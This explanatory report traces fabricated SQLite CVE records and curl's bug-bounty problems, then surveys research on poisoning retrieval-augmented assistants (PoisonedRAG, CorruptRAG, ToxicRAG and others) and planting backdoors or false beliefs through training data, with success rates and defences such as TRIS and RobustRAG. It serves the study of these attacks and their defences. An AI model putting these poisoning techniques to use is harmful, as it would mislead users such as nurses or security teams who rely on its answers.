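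The main purpose of VirusTotal's policy change seems to have been fairness. Richard Barger of the security company ThreatConnect, quoted in Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security's 'Old Guard' And New Generation*, described newer companies as "piggybacking" on established ones without sharing anything in return. A company can follow the contribution rule and still copy from others. Zhu and colleagues found strongly correlated scanners in data collected more than two years after the change.

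### How a software flaw gets a CVE record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each known software flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2026-51302, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers. Many software makers assign them for their own products, and MITRE, a US non-profit that helps run the programme, assigns them for many other products.

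Anyone can report a software flaw through MITRE's public form. The form does not verify the submitter's identity, and it lets the submitter propose a severity score (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). Scores run from 0 to 10, and 9 or higher counts as critical. A score describes how serious the flaw would be if the description were true, so a high score is not evidence that the flaw exists.

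The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then copies the record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST staff can add a score and a standardised list of affected products and versions, which is called enrichment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also enriches records. Other databases and commercial scanners import the resulting records. A typical scanner compares the software on an organisation's computers with the lists of affected versions and raises an alert for each match, without testing for the flaw itself.

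NIST's analysts used to examine new records by hand, which provided a check late in the process. A surge of reports led the agency to pause most of this analysis in February 2024. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 records were waiting to be analyzed, according to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*. Berger notes that no remaining step requires anyone to reproduce a flaw.

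### Fifty-four invented flaws

In late July 2026, a new account on the code-sharing site GitHub published 55 descriptions of software flaws, many of which received CVE identifiers. Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, concluded that 54 were invented and that the other described a real bug with unverified details. Many of the descriptions concerned SQLite, a small database program that runs inside many phones, browsers and other applications. The rest concerned an image library and an audio decoder.

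Berger checked six of the SQLite entries in detail. In all six, the alleged flaw was that SQLite kept using memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker crash or take over a program. Berger compared each description with SQLite's source code, built the official versions, and ran the demonstration that came with each entry. None of the demonstrations caused a crash.

| Entry | NVD score | What Berger found |
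|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The function supposedly at fault did not exist until 2025, after the affected version |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The supposed fix did not exist, as nobody had changed that file between the two versions |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines were a comment and an unrelated instruction |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The function supposedly at fault was missing from the affected version |
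| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines were 3,555 and 3,575, in a file of 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function existed, but the entry described it incorrectly |

An AI-text detector classified the descriptions as machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, but the case against the entries does not depend on who or what wrote them. Berger offers no motive. The account's owner may have wanted credit for finding flaws or believed a language model's output.

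The NVD rated several of the entries critical, as did CISA in its enrichment data. Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later. Neither score was accurate, because the flaw did not exist. Anyone who looked up the entry would have found several respected organisations treating the flaw as real, as if each had confirmed it. Their information came from the same unverified GitHub page, much as many verdicts on VirusTotal can come from one company.

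### How the entries came down

On the morning of 28 July, Red Hat's security team opened a ticket, *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (Nair, 2026), about one of the flaws for Fedora, a free version of Linux. Less than five hours later, the Fedora maintainer Petr Khartskhaev made the first correction, replying that the reports were "completely bogus". He had found that the version listed as affected did not contain the code in question, and had tried the demonstration without success.

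Removing the entry from the CVE list took longer. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, began receiving emails from security analysts on 29 July. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) complained that MITRE accepts records from anybody without validation, "but boy do they require validation to get one taken down!" MITRE did not contact the SQLite developers before publishing the records and, according to Hipp, ignored their objections and acted only after several other parties complained.

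Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE appeared to reject the whole batch on 31 July. Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, explained that MITRE and most other authorities that handle other people's software "operate on the honor system". They often lack the money to check a report or access to the software concerned. The same limits apply when they correct mistakes. If MITRE did reject every entry, it also removed the record of the one real bug.

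A software project can become a numbering authority and control the records about its own code. If SQLite had done this, its developers would have recognised these entries as nonsense and stopped them. Hipp looked at the requirements and declined, saying, "Yikes, that's a lot of process." Such an authority also has a conflict of interest, because it can reject a valid report that would embarrass it.

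### Whether AI tools acted on the false entries

Security teams increasingly use AI agents to find and repair the code behind a reported flaw. Berger warns that an agent given a false entry could search for a function that does not exist or change working code to fix an imaginary problem, a risk The Next Web calls the real danger.

Berger and The Next Web both describe the danger as a possibility and give no example, and there is no public evidence that it happened. The best-documented consequence, the Fedora ticket, took up some of a human maintainer's time. Agents may have wasted effort on the entries without anyone reporting it, particularly as the episode lasted only a few days.

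An agent that tries to repair a nonexistent flaw might create a real one. SANS, a security training organisation, describes research by 1Password in which two advanced models wrote repairs for six recently disclosed flaws. More than half the time, the repair failed, introduced a new flaw, or both. Those flaws were real, so the research does not show what a model would do with a false entry. A capable model might notice that the entry does not match the code.

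Hipp reports that the Linux company SUSE ran many of the entries through Claude, Anthropic's language model, which labelled them "fabricated". He does not say how many entries SUSE tested or whether Claude also labelled any genuine ones that way. A program with the right version of the source code can easily check whether a named function exists, but an assistant that retrieves only the CVE record cannot.

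### The end of curl's paid reporting programme

Some software projects run bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended theirs at the end of January 2026 because they could not keep up with bad reports. In ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg says the project had received seven reports within 16 hours and twenty already that year. The team spent "a good while" on the seven and concluded that none was a security flaw, though some described real bugs.

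Stenberg's explanation concerned money more than AI. The notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* says the bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to look for flaws and, in some cases, to invent them. Someone who can generate reports with little effort needs only one to succeed, while the volunteers must read them all. Berger similarly says of the SQLite entries that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to write but as long as ever to check.

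The project also threatened to ridicule people who wasted its time. Stenberg defended this as one of the better ways to get the message across, though after a long discussion with one such reporter he described many of them as ordinary, misled people who might learn from it. NASA's aviation reporting system does nearly the opposite and takes great care to reassure reporters. Public ridicule may deter careless reporters, but it could also deter a beginner who has found a real flaw and is unsure of it.

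When curl ended the payments, it also moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026), on Stenberg's blog, calls the move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne in March. Later that year, the blog reported that bad AI reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 per cent of them identified confirmed security flaws, at least as high a share as in 2024. The share that identified ordinary bugs had also risen.

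Ending payments may have discouraged people from sending guesses, but AI models also improved over those months, and curl's figures are not enough to separate the two causes. Almost every report curl now receives involves AI, so a ban on machine-written reports would exclude useful ones too. Even before the bounty closed, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

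Voss recounts that a version of SQLite released in April 2026, the same year as the false entries, brought a rush of AI-assisted bug reports, followed by three rounds of repairs. The last round mostly fixed bugs that AI had found. If the developers had refused machine-written reports, they would have avoided some nonsense but left those bugs for someone else to find, possibly an attacker.

False reports also do not always contain obvious mistakes such as missing functions. *AI in Vulnerability Discovery* (Cashdollar and Lefton, 2026) describes an example from a security camera maker's software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported a critical flaw, scored 9.8, that would let an attacker run commands on the device. The code it quoted was real and looked dangerous, but the value an attacker could control had to be a whole number, so it could not contain a command. Someone had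 to trace that value through the program to find this out. At curl's current confirmation rate, its volunteers do this kind of checking on about six reports for every security flaw they find.

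## Experiments on planting false documents where an AI system looks things up

An assistant that looked up one of the invented SQLite flaws would have received a confident description of it, and its answer would have depended on what else it retrieved and how the model weighed the documents. Researchers have studied this by adding false documents to a collection, asking the assistant questions, and counting how often it gives the answer the attacker chose. They have also tested defences, some of which work well against the attacks they were built for.

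Unreliable documents can lead an AI system to give wrong answers even when no attacker planted them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages.

The experiments below use encyclopaedia articles, news and web pages, not incident reports. Any conclusion from them about incident databases is an inference.

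### The two conditions for a successful attack

First, the software has to retrieve the planted document. Let Q be the question and T₁, T₂, … the documents in the collection. One model, f, turns the question into an embedding, and another, g, does the same for each document (f and g may be the same model). A common similarity score is

s(Q, Tᵢ) = f(Q) · g(Tᵢ)

The dot means that the software multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. It then gives the model the k documents with the highest scores, where k is often 5.

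Suppose a nurse asks the infusion-pump assistant about an alarm, and the five best genuine reports score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. A fabricated report that scores 0.73 takes fifth place and pushes out the one that scored 0.71.

Second, the model has to base its answer on the planted document rather than the others. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that neither condition is enough alone. When they planted texts that just repeated the question, the software retrieved all of them, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3 per cent of the time. Texts optimised to steer the model but not to resemble the question succeeded 2 per cent of the time, because the software never retrieved them.

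### Five false texts among millions

Zou and colleagues' attack, PoisonedRAG, meets both conditions by combining wording close to the question with a short passage that states a false answer. In the harder version of their test, the attacker could not read the collection or use the search software or the model.

The team used three standard collections of questions and documents. Natural Questions has 2.7 million texts and HotpotQA has 5.2 million, both from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8.8 million from the web. For each collection, the team chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five false texts per question. The assistant retrieved five texts at a time.

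With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the assistant gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the Natural Questions, 99 per cent of the HotpotQA questions and 91 per cent of the MS-MARCO questions. Across eight models, including GPT-4, the rate ranged from 88 to 99 per cent. Before the attack, PaLM 2 answered 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

These rates are so high partly because the attacker planted as many texts as the assistant retrieved. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96 per cent of what the assistant retrieved, so the model had almost no genuine evidence. But when the assistant retrieved 50 texts for each HotpotQA question, about a tenth of them planted, it still gave the attacker's answer 41 per cent of the time.

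The attack also did not change the answers to any of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and 0.3 per cent of those questions retrieved a planted text. An organisation that tested its assistant on a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Removing duplicates had no effect because each planted passage was worded differently. Filtering out unnatural language failed because a language model had written the passages fluently. Rephrasing the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions dataset only from 97 to 87 per cent.

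### Attacks with one document

An attacker might struggle to get five false documents for one question past whoever runs a database, so later researchers tried to succeed with one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52 and 69 per cent when it was limited to one planted text per question. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84 to 98 per cent of the time across three collections and four OpenAI models.

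CorruptRAG plants text stating that the accepted answer is out of date. This gives the model a reason to disregard the genuine documents, however many there are. When Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts to what the model received, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69 to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97 to 80 per cent. A language model they used to detect the attacks caught 10 per cent of them and raised a false alarm in 20 per cent of clean cases.

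In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also plant a single document. Their attack, AuthChain, supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that turns the false answer into a story. The document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly accept the new one.

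Lu and colleagues compared the attacks with one planted document per question. The table gives the range of success rates across four models:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
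| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Success rates depend heavily on the set-up. CorruptRAG's fixed template succeeded at least 84 per cent of the time in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but at most 58 per cent of the time here, where the models and search software were different.

The collections in this comparison were also tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was false. The MS-MARCO collection was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages. The software retrieved a planted document for only 66 per cent of the MS-MARCO questions, yet 61 to 63 per cent of the answers were the attacker's. The attack therefore failed mainly when no planted document was retrieved, and the model usually gave the attacker's answer when one was.

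Lu and colleagues also note that they ran each test once, on question samples that may have differed between attacks, tried no defences, and used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may handle conflicting documents better, so the percentages could overstate the danger for an assistant built on one of them. A more capable model would still need some way to tell which document is wrong.

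### Filtering what the assistant retrieves

One kind of defence removes suspicious documents after the search and before the model receives them. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters:

- **The clustering filter** computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the retrieved documents into three groups by similarity, and keeps only the largest group.
- **The wording filter** discards a document if its opening words nearly repeat the question.
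- **The knowledge check** has a language model answer the question without any documents, then discards documents that strongly contradict this answer. It keeps a document if it cannot judge it.

By default, the knowledge check runs only when the other two filters disagree. The team planted five PoisonedRAG texts per question and retrieved 50 documents at a time, with GPT-3.5-turbo writing the answers:

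| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no filter | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers, attack and no filter | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers, attack and TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

Most of this improvement came from the wording filter, which on its own cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67 to 4 per cent. It works because PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the question. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead, the software still retrieved almost all the planted texts, and the clustering and wording filters together left attack success at 32 per cent. Running the knowledge check every time lowered attack success to 15 per cent and raised correct answers from 43 to 61 per cent, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which may be too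 long for a nurse responding to a pump alarm.

In the paraphrasing test, the clustering filter removed about 17 of the 50 documents per question, only two or three of which were planted. It removed about half of the planted documents and about a third of the genuine ones. Losing genuine documents matters little when dozens of web pages give the same fact, but in an incident database the filter could remove the only report of an unusual failure.

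TRIS also requires the assistant to retrieve many documents. When it retrieved only five, the clusters were unreliable and the attack succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time. With ten or more, the rate fell to 3 or 4 per cent. The infusion-pump assistant, which retrieves five reports, would have to retrieve more to use this defence.

Bin Munir and colleagues compared TRIS with another filter, TrustRAG, which scores documents for trustworthiness. TrustRAG did about as well on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but let 20 per cent of attacks through on MS-MARCO. When they turned on TrustRAG's language-model check and paraphrased the attacks, they found no clear difference between the two systems on a sample of 30 questions. Neither system comes with a guarantee, and the team did not test attackers who know which model does the clustering.

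### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, limits the influence of false documents without trying to identify them. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the software then combines the answers. A planted document can corrupt the answer based on it, but it cannot make the model disregard the other documents, even if it contains a claim that they are all outdated.

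The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose the nurse asks whether a certain alarm is usually false, the assistant retrieves five reports, and every genuine report that it finds says no. The planted reports all say yes and rank first:

| Planted reports | Votes for "no" | Votes for "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Planted reports decide the answer if they make up at least three of the top five results. It makes no difference whether the database holds five genuine reports about the alarm or five hundred, because the system counts only the top five.

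#### What a certified guarantee promises

Most defences come with a success rate against known attacks, but that rate may not hold against a cleverer attack. Xiang and colleagues instead calculate a certificate for each test question, which guarantees a minimum answer quality as long as the attacker plants no more than a set number of the retrieved documents. The guarantee holds whatever the planted documents contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

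Suppose a system takes a majority vote over k retrieved documents, and an attacker can plant at most m of them. The planted documents can push out only the m lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top k − m genuine documents always stay. If the leading answer among these is ahead of the runner-up by more than m votes, the attacker cannot change the result. In the pump example with m = 2, three genuine reports remain and lead by three, so the answer is safe. With m = 3, the answer is not safe because only two genuine reports remain and their lead of two is less than m.

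The guarantee may not cover a question if the attacker plants more documents than the limit allows. It can also fail if too few genuine documents address the question. If only one of the five reports mentions this alarm and the rest give no answer, one planted report would force a tie and two would outvote it. The guarantee can also fail when genuine reports disagree. If three describe the alarm as real and two describe it as false, replacing one of the three with a planted report that calls it false reverses the result.

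A certificate also requires a test question with a known correct answer and documents that nobody has tampered with. The share of test questions that pass suggests how the assistant will do on similar questions, but it does not guarantee the answer a nurse receives today.

#### What the guarantee costs

Free-text answers are harder to count than votes, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore takes keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer using only the remaining keywords. To issue a certificate, the software goes through every set of keywords an attacker could cause to remain and checks the worst resulting answer.

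On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary assistant, so the defence did not reduce accuracy there. But the certificate covered only 38 per cent of the questions, and the evaluation mostly allowed just one planted passage out of ten. Many of the other correct answers would probably survive an attack, but this is not guaranteed. Against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG cut success rates from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

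Accuracy can fall when a question requires facts from more than one document, as HotpotQA's questions do. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA under attack, it answered only 5 per cent of questions correctly in their main comparison. In a smaller test of 30 questions, it answered 53 to 67 per cent correctly, depending on the settings. They could not reconcile the two results, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Producing separate answers also takes more computing. Their version made 31 to 36 model calls per question.

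Incident analysts often need to combine reports. One report might say that a porter dropped a pump, and another that the same pump later failed to sound an alarm. A model that reads them separately cannot connect them. Xiang and colleagues allow the model to read documents in small groups, but this reduces the number of votes. Ten documents read in pairs give five votes instead of ten, and one planted document can spoil a pair's vote.

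### Would these attacks work on incident databases?

For comparison, Zou and colleagues planted passages that stated the false answer in normal prose, without repeating the question. This attack is the closest to an ordinary fabricated report. On Natural Questions, the software retrieved about half of these passages, and the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, it retrieved nearly all of them, and the attack always succeeded. A fabricated report about a pump alarm would share words with a nurse's question about that alarm, so its writer might need no special technique, and the wording filter would have nothing to remove.

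Incident databases are most useful for rare events, but these are also the events with the fewest genuine reports to compete with a planted one. Zhang and colleagues found that even among 50 general-knowledge questions, most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five results. A new fault in one pump model might have only one or two genuine reports. Retrieving 50 documents instead of five would mostly add reports about other faults, which cannot counter a false report about this one.

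**Narratives that a model cannot check.** The knowledge check in TRIS compares each document with what the language model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tried it on ten questions about events after that training. It reached no verdict on any of them and removed nothing, although the other two filters still caught every planted text. Even a far better model would be unfamiliar with a hospital's own incidents, because nobody has published what happened on the ward. If the model was trained on relevant material, such as a pump's manual, the check might discard a true report that the manual is wrong, which may be exactly the kind of report the database is meant to collect.

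**Lookup by identifier.** Some databases do not need a similarity search. A security assistant that looks up a flaw by its CVE number receives only that record, so a false record does not have to outrank others. For the invented SQLite flaws, the defence that worked was comparing the record with the program's source code, but a nurse's account of a night shift has no equivalent to check it against.

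In the experiments, the attacker could add documents freely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They found 42 that mainly attack the stored documents, but only four whose main defence protects those documents. Most defences start after the false text is in the collection. Many incident databases, by contrast, have long had staff who read reports as they arrive.

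NASA's aviation system would be a difficult target, because analysts screen the reports and publish only a selection. They also merge accounts of the same event, so three fabricated reports of one event might count as only one vote. To win the vote in the pump example, an attacker would need to fabricate reports of three separate events, each plausible and interesting enough to publish. A document in the style of ToxicRAG would also look out of place, because pilots describe what happened on a flight and do not usually report that several institutions have revised their positions.

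VAERS is more exposed to planted reports than the pump database because anyone can file one. Only staff can file in the pump database, which blocks outsiders but not a disgruntled employee. Zou and colleagues name insiders as one possible source of false texts in a company's private collection.

An assistant's search is harder to manipulate if it relies on a report's coded terms, because staff usually choose those terms, while an attacker can choose the words of the narrative. A hospital could also restrict the search to reports about the pump models it owns, but neither step shows whether a reported event took place.

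The experiments also made the attack easier by giving the attacker the exact question in advance and using questions with short factual answers. A nurse's wording is less predictable, though rephrasing the questions reduced PoisonedRAG's success only modestly. A nurse's question, such as "What should I check when this alarm sounds?", may also have six reasonable answers, and a planted report might add a bad seventh without replacing the others. The published success rates do not measure that kind of harm.

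### Honest reports that mislead the assistant

These defences target documents that someone wrote to deceive. TRIS looks for texts that repeat the question, fall outside the largest group or contradict common knowledge. RobustRAG limits how much a few bad documents can affect the answer. Honest but unrepresentative reports usually have none of the features TRIS looks for, and there may be many such reports.

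The law firm's two hundred clients all reported injuries from one pump. If someone asks the assistant which pump is the most dangerous, their reports could easily fill all five places. The clustering filter would keep them as the largest group and might discard a report about a rival pump. A majority vote would be unanimous, and by the rule above the answer would even be safe against two planted reports, although the reports behind it came from a lawyer's client list.

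Reporting bias can have the same effect without a campaign. Suppose nurses often silence a certain alarm. When no harm results, some file a near-miss report, but when a patient is harmed, the case goes to a separate investigation file that the assistant does not search. The assistant then retrieves five true reports in which silencing the alarm did no harm. Aviation tools trained only on flights that landed safely have the same gap.

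Retrieving more documents does not correct the bias, since the additional reports come from the same biased collection. A stricter filter could make the bias worse by removing the few reports that contradict the rest. The assistant would need information from outside the retrieved texts, such as how many pumps are in use, who filed each report and which kinds of cases are reported elsewhere.

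## Experiments on false documents in training data

A false document in training data alters the model's parameters, which the model uses for every later answer, whereas one in a searchable collection affects an answer only if the software retrieves it.

The damage can take three forms. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when a certain trigger is present. Researchers use "false belief" to mean a wrong claim that the model gives to everyone who asks. The model can also overestimate how common an event is because people report it often, even if every report is true.

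A model trained on the infusion-pump database might have a backdoor that makes it give bad advice only when a question contains a certain serial number. A false belief might lead the model to tell every nurse that a certain alarm is harmless. A skewed model might blame a flat battery for almost any fault, because staff report flat batteries more reliably than other problems.

None of the poisoning experiments below used incident reports, so what they imply for incident databases is an inference.

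### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a certain share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

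The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by comparing the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

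The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. One person could write 250 documents, but supplying 0.1 per cent of the largest model's text would have taken about 155,000 of them. A bigger training set also gives an attacker more places to plant documents without increasing the number needed.

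Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task, gave a similar result. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger in more than 80 per cent of cases, whether the rest of the data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### When clean data helps and when it does not

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they expanded the training data with 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael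 and to none of the others.

The team's explanation is that the first 5,000 examples all combined the number task with the name Michael, so there was no way to tell from the data which of the two went with German. The clean lists provided the contrast. The effect disappeared when the team removed the name from the poisoned examples.

Training a model on a doubtful batch of reports alone might not reveal a problem, because the batch could seem harmless and still cause damage once it joins the rest of the database. A product name might serve as the trigger, since it appears in some reports and not others.

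The share of false text does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger portion of the training text than attackers usually would, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Standard theory predicts that a is 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number.

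Halder and colleagues trace this to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Limiting how much any one example can influence the model during training keeps out some poison, but also discards part of what the rare true examples could teach. They solved a simplified version of the problem, in which a parameter q describes how common extreme examples are. With q = 4, cutting the share of corrupted data by a factor of ten reduces the damage about 32-fold if data are plentiful, but less than 5-fold if data are scarce relative to the size of the model. The smaller reduction may be closer for an incident database, which is small and valuable mainly for its rare events, although the formula describes a simple regression and not a language model.

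### Medical misinformation in training text

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in a training set. NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study, says the training set was the Pile, a popular collection of text for language models. The study concluded that even a small amount of misinformation can produce a model that endangers patients, according to a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

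*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the training data, harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The rise is modest, and ordinary users might have seen a smaller one because the prompts were adversarial. The benchmark result is more troubling, because a hospital that chose a model by its scores could not have told the poisoned version from a clean one.

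The team also built a check that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a map of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful output, and 81.3 per cent of what it flagged was harmful. For every 1,000 harmful passages, it would therefore wrongly flag about 211 others. The check only filters the output, so the model stays poisoned. Like the knowledge check in TRIS, it would have nothing to compare a hospital's own incidents against.

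### What models pick up from misleading posts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained existing models on plausible false claims. At poisoning ratios of 50 to 100 per cent, more than 55 per cent of responses flipped from the correct fact to the false one, again without a drop in overall performance. Few incident databases would contain that much false material about a common event, but for a rare fault with two genuine reports, two fabricated ones would bring the ratio to 50 per cent.

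A later paper, *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), tested the effect of real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had announced legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arson arrests. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of a short round of further training, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. It presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

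Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a search for the false number would have missed the rest. To find out which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately:

| Wording in the training text | Number in the training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0% |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0% |
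| Arrests for arson | 24 | 58.3% |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 66.7% |

Models learned the false story from the wording even when the number was right. Incident reports have the same weakness. "The pump caused an overdose" and "the patient had an overdose while on the pump" may describe the same event, and a model trained on many reports of the first kind could learn a cause that nobody established.

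The clearest contrary result comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted opinions that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how often the model rated a statement in favour of the planted choice as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. They then instruction-tuned the models, which means fine-tuning them on example conversations so that they work as assistants. These are the results when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the original training tokens:

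| Parameters | Before tuning: clean | Before tuning: poisoned | After tuning: clean | After tuning: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Most of the effect faded after tuning, and it faded more in the larger models. A company that tunes a poisoned model into an assistant may therefore remove much of the bias without knowing it was there, but the bias remains if the company uses the model as it is to sort reports or compute embeddings. The models were small, and a preference between two brands may be easier to remove than a claim about a specific event.

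### True reports and a skewed sense of what is common

A model that predicts missing words does best when its probabilities match the proportions in its training text. Those proportions depend on what people report. Suppose that altitude mistakes and episodes of crew fatigue are equally common, with 1,000 of each a year. Pilots report 30 per cent of the altitude mistakes, because they want the waiver of penalties, but only 5 per cent of the fatigue episodes. The database then has 300 reports of altitude mistakes and 50 of fatigue, and a well-trained model will treat altitude mistakes as six times as common. For any two kinds of event, A and B:

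odds in the reports = odds in reality × (reporting rate of A ÷ reporting rate of B)

A better-trained model matches the odds in the reports more closely. Someone would have to fabricate 250 reports of altitude mistakes to cause the same distortion in a database with 50 reports of each kind.

None of the experiments above tests this outcome, because none trained a model on true but unrepresentative reports. Graf and colleagues came closest by measuring a shift in probabilities, but they produced it with planted opinions. Souly and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor, and the medical and bushfire studies demonstrated false beliefs.

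An incident database is most likely to skew a model's estimates of how common different events are. This can happen without an attacker, even if every report is checked for accuracy. A model could also realistically learn false claims about rare events with few genuine reports, or where many reporters share the same mistaken explanation. A backdoor is the least likely outcome, since someone would have to file many reports with the same unusual feature and have a reason to exploit it later.

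### Would 250 false reports mislead an aviation model?

In a corpus of 250,000 narratives, 250 reports make up 0.1 per cent, roughly 600 times the share that was enough to plant a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. An aviation model might therefore seem easy to attack.

In *Aviation-BERT*, Chandra, Jing and colleagues started with BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters already trained on Wikipedia and books. They continued its training on text from 223,576 ASRS reports and 84,281 NTSB reports. One report can contain several texts, such as two crew members' narratives and an analyst's synopsis, and the team had 546,789 texts after cleaning.

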